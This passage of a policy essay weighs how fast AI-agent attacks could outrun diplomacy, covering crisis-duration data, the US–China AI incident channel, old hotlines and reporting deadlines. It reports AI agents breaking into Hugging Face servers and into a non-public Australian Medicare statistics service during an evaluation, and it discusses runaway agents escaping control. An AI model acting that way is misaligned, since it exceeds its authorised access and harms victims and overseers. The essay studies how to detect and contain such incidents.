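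Very fast events can also end before leaders hear of them. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dealt with the Soviet false alarm of 1983, so his country's leaders had no decision to make and there was no crisis to record. The absence of recorded crises shorter than two days may partly reflect how long it takes for an event to reach a head of government and for several states to feel safe again, so it doesn't show that dangerous events always last longer than that.

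The project also has no code for a crisis triggered by an autonomous system or an unidentified attacker. Brecher and Wilkenfeld allow four kinds of source for a trigger: a single state, several states, events inside the state in crisis, or a non-state actor such as a rebel group. A researcher would have to assign an attack by runaway AI agents to the company that built them or to its government, even if neither had ordered it. The data may include crises that began with an unknown attacker, but readers could not identify them from the codes.

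A government could also mistakenly blame a rival for an attack by AI agents that the rival knew nothing about, creating a crisis that only one side was aware of. Using data up to 1994, Hewitt and Wilkenfeld identified 109 "one-sided" crises, in which only one of the adversaries saw itself in crisis, and found that states behaved significantly differently in them. Chiba and Johnson excluded such crises, so the median of 70 days does not cover the kind that an unexplained AI attack might most easily cause.

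Wilkenfeld and Quinn (2023), researchers on the project, describe a growing class of crises caused by threats that cross borders, including pandemics and weaknesses in cybersecurity. But the project's data end in 2021, before AI agents could carry out attacks largely by themselves. *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (2026), the project's new overview, has 20 chapters on subjects such as alliances, migration and nuclear weapons. No chapter title mentions cyberattacks or crises caused by AI, although one chapter uses a language model to classify events.

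### Two ways to read the record

Someone who expects diplomacy to have time can point out that none of the 255 crises ended within a day. If AI crises came from the same population, a standard calculation would put the share ending within a day below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence:

1 − 0.05^(1/255) = 0.012

Even with Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, the American government took six days to choose its first public response. In a crisis involving AI, governments would still need time to establish facts, consult allies and bargain. If an AI attack led one state to accuse another, the resulting dispute would probably last weeks or months, like earlier ones.

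The 1.2% may instead have no bearing on machine-speed events, because they come from a different population from past crises. Leaders set the pace of those crises. They could wait before responding, and their opponents usually waited too. Slammer and the agents inside Hugging Face could continue without human decisions. If states also let automated weapons respond to each other, as in the flash-war argument, leaders could lose control of the pace of a military crisis, which has no precedent in the dataset.

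The record supports the first reading for disputes between governments and the second for the harm that starts those disputes. If a government had suspected a rival state of the attack on Hugging Face, it would have faced the same problem as Kennedy on 27 October, because the rival might not even have known about the attack. Kennedy could spend his first six days thinking because the missiles stayed where they were, but a government dealing with AI agents would have that long only if someone had already stopped the agents.

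## The US–China incident channel and the deadlines for reporting AI incidents

A government under attack by AI agents may need to ask another government whether it ordered the attack. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create an incident channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. By late November neither had announced that the channel was working. Governments can only report incidents they know about, so the channel's usefulness also depends on how soon companies tell them.

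### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The talks behind the channel began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, says Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and that Trump promised to receive Xi in Washington that autumn. China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI, according to Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, which is a different task from warning another government about an incident.

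| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| 19–20 September | Bessent discusses an incident channel with Chinese officials |
| 25 September | The White House announces the agreement |
| 10 November | Bessent describes the channel in a speech in New York |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes the US proposal in September as a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The leaders agreed to it at their Washington summit a few days later, 131 days after the May fact sheet. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

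ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the one sentence each government published about the AI channel. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The Chinese sentence is almost the same but keeps the term AI. The lack of any definition of "incident" could matter in an emergency, though the difference in names probably won't.

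*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) appeared eight days after the announcement. The system was still a future proposal in that headline, which fits an agreement in principle that left the details for later.

In prepared remarks for his speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations on 10 November, Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he said either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. Taken literally, that leaves out an attack by agents of unknown origin, which was Hugging Face's situation for several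 days in July.

The Shenzhen meeting lasted an hour and produced no published rules for the channel. Xi called for coordination against AI's risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In a speech at the wider summit, Trump rejected any "globalist regulation" of AI. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that day that the two sides still had to settle the channel's details. The leaders' next chance is the G20 summit in Miami in December, which both are expected to attend, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

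### What would trigger a message

In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what a notification would contain. The question was still open two months later, when The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted the investor Stephen Wu asking whether a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash would count.

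Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

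Under Triolo's threshold, a government could send a warning as soon as it learned of a break-in, perhaps days before any damage. But it might have to send many warnings, most about minor events. Chan's threshold would produce fewer messages, but they would come after the hospital had lost its computers. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, the July attack would have met Triolo's threshold immediately and might never have met Chan's.

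Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. They exclude gradual problems but include the theft of a model by a third party. They would leave attacks attributed to a state to other channels, and would also keep disputes about attribution out of the incident channel.

That last rule would be hard to follow. On the first day of an attack, a government may not know whether it is dealing with a malfunction or an enemy, and it would want to ask. Even a factual reply would largely settle attribution. For example, the reply might be that certain agents belong to a particular American company and that the company has stopped them.

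The governments also haven't named the people who would answer. Karson and Koh suggest the State Department, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models under agreements with the main American developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. The diplomats would know how to run such a line, and the technical agencies could judge whether a message was serious. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders, so the technical staff would need a fast way to alert them.

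The contents of a message raise a similar difficulty. A useful message would probably identify the model, the addresses it was working from, when it started and whether anyone had stopped it. It might also have to describe the flaw the agents had used, which the recipient could then exploit. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

### Why the existing lines are too slow

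The United States and China already have a hotline between their capitals and a separate Defense Telephone Link. Karson and Koh report that a call on the defence link requires 48 hours' notice. OpenAI's agents took under 13 hours to get from their first command on a Hugging Face server to control of several groups of servers. A call requested at the moment of that first command would have connected about 35 hours after the agents gained that control.

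American officials called Beijing on the hotline after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan in 2001. Nobody answered either time. China also left the defence link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

A new line could easily drop the 48-hour procedure, but it would not make anyone answer. If Chinese leaders ignored the calls because they wanted time to decide on a position, or wanted to show their anger, they could ignore an AI channel for the same reasons.

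Karson and Koh try to reduce this risk by putting the channel in civilian agencies, which they expect to suffer less from political disputes than military agencies would, and by having staff exchange routine messages between emergencies. They also want the staff to understand AI. An officer who doesn't know what model weights are probably won't see why their theft is urgent.

### The first hotline

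The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, 235 days after Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The line opened 71 days later, on 30 August. It carried typed messages instead of speech, which gave translators an exact text to work from and leaders a little time to think.

One of its best-recorded uses came during the Six-Day War. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. An American carrier sent aircraft to investigate, and Soviet commanders could have taken them for the start of an American intervention. A little over three hours after the attack began, President Johnson sent the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, a message explaining the aircraft's purpose. Kosygin replied that he had passed the message on to Egypt's president.

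The message didn't help the Liberty's crew, who had already been attacked, but it removed one possible cause of a larger conflict. An AI channel would most plausibly serve the same purpose. Most of the three hours went to finding out what had happened and who had done it, and very little to transmitting a few typed lines.

Slow negotiations are a poor guide to how fast a finished channel would work, because a channel takes months to build but minutes to use. The delay matters if an emergency comes before the channel is ready. At the pace of the 1963 US–Soviet hotline, a channel agreed on 25 September 2026 would open on 5 December. That date is optimistic, because the 1963 agreement specified the cable route and the equipment at each end, while the American and Chinese governments have each published only one sentence about their channel.

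### When companies and governments have to report

Triolo expects that both governments will first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Several such rules exist, with deadlines ranging from one to fifteen days. The table also includes the International Health Regulations, the treaty under which countries report outbreaks to the WHO.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock | Must harm have occurred? |
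|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models to the state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident | Yes, except for certain kinds of deception by a model |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models to a state office | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe it happened | Largely as in California |
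| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider to national authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider becomes aware of the incident | Yes |
| EU code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Developers who signed it to the EU's AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Usually, but the theft of weights counts as a breach in itself |
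| International Health Regulations | Governments to the WHO | 24 hours | National authorities have assessed the event | No, a potential emergency is enough |

None of these deadlines is counted from the incident itself, so a company that takes six months to notice that its agents broke into a hospital has not missed any of them.

The rules also differ on theft. Under California's law, the theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer could discover that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model and have no duty under this provision to tell the state. The European code requires the same developer to report the theft within five days, when governments may still be able to keep the copy from spreading.

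Health authorities solved a similar problem by considering what an event could lead to. They ask whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread across borders and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. It must always report even a single case of smallpox. Authorities have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report, and the government should notify the WHO within three days of the report reaching them.

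The health regulations are also the only entry in the table designed to warn the rest of the world. A developer in San Francisco may take 15 days to report an incident to California, and the state's law sets no deadline for California to tell the federal government or for the federal government to tell China.

Karson and Koh report that China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and that Xi has recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. China's rules for cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, also require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within an hour, and these would probably include an attack by an AI agent.

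The Chinese government could therefore hear about an attack by American AI agents from the victim long before the American government heard about it from the developer. It might then use the channel to ask about agents that nobody in the American government knew existed.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's agents entered non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes.

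OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Without the exact day in August, the stages can only be given as ranges:

| Stage | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 18 June | A day in August | 44–74 days |
| Investigation, decision and notification | The same day in August | 10 September | 10–40 days |

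A hotline between governments would have shortened neither stage. It could have saved time only between the US government learning of the breach and the Australian government learning of it, and these close allies can already telephone each other. They lacked the information, which went unnoticed in a company's records for at least six weeks.

A strict reporting deadline would have helped with the second stage. Suppose each of the following limits had applied from the day OpenAI found out:

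| Deadline | Latest notification, counted from the break-in |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | Day 45–75 |
| 72 hours | Day 47–77 |
| 5 days | Day 49–79 |
| 15 days | Day 59–89 |

Even the strictest deadline would have cut the 84 days by less than half. The loosest, which allows 15 days, might have made no difference, because OpenAI's notification on 10 September met it if the company found out on or after 26 August. California's law would probably not have required a report, since nobody was hurt. Triolo's proposed trigger for the US–China channel would cover a breach like this one, but Chan's would not.

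A channel could speed up detection if it carried questions as well as warnings, though someone at the victim's end would still have to notice a problem first. If the Australian service had spotted the intruder in June and its government had asked American developers to search their records, OpenAI might have found the agent weeks earlier. A similar exchange between two companies exposed Hugging Face's attackers.

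The same 84 days would have been much more dangerous if the portal had been Chinese. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and quoted in The Straits Times, doubts that either government could currently assure the other that such an intrusion was not "a deliberate attack". If Beijing had asked in June, American officials could have replied in good faith that they knew of no American involvement, then learned in August that there was some. A mistaken denial could damage trust more than silence, so officials using such a channel should probably first promise a search of the companies' records and hold any denial until the search is finished.

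### Agreements made beforehand

Some events unfold too fast for such an exchange. The ready-made measures that Chatham House recommends could eliminate most of the time spent deciding how to respond, because governments would already have agreed on what to do. The people on duty would only have to confirm that the agreed conditions apply.

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon also had to try at once to make it harmless or destroy it, and did not have to negotiate first.

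An AI version could require a government to have runaway agents stopped as soon as it received agreed evidence of where they were running. For example, a Chinese company might notice an attack by American agents two hours after it starts. Its government might take half an hour to send a standard form to request a halt, and the developer might have agreed in advance to stop suspect agents within an hour of a request. The agents would then be stopped within three and a half hours, well inside the 13 hours that the agents needed at Hugging Face. If officials instead spent a day arguing about whether the developer must comply, the agents would finish before anyone stopped them. They would also finish if the victim took 58 hours to notice the attack, as Hugging Face may have done.

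No process that goes through a government office would have caught the Slammer worm in its first ten minutes. Agreements could still help with an event that fast if they were in force before it began. Governments could require automatic limits that cut off an AI agent when it starts attacking outside systems, and they could promise to wait a set number of hours before retaliating for a cyberattack.

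The closest thing so far to such a commitment concerns weapons. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must keep, which the reported promise doesn't do. Liao also sees a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or widen a war, and officials would need such scenarios before they could write rules for them.

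All of this assumes the other side cooperates. China could leave the new channel unanswered, as it did with the old one. Karson and Koh worry that China might also demand concessions for taking part, as it has for earlier arrangements. A government could use questions about an incident to learn how well its rival detects intrusions. It could also carry out an attack, blame a runaway agent and use the channel to persuade the victim to hold off.

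Karson and Koh's best protection against such bargaining is that both governments fear the same accidents and so want the line to work. That may be true of escaped agents, but it is less obviously true of AI as a whole. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He thought the modest results of the September summit might already be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

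Karson and Koh would keep the channel voluntary and its commitments unenforceable. That makes it easier to agree on, but neither side could count on a reply, and a victim would have to keep defending itself while it waited. The safest measures to agree on are therefore those that don't depend on a reply. For example, an American developer that stops its own agents protects a Chinese hospital even if Beijing doesn't respond.
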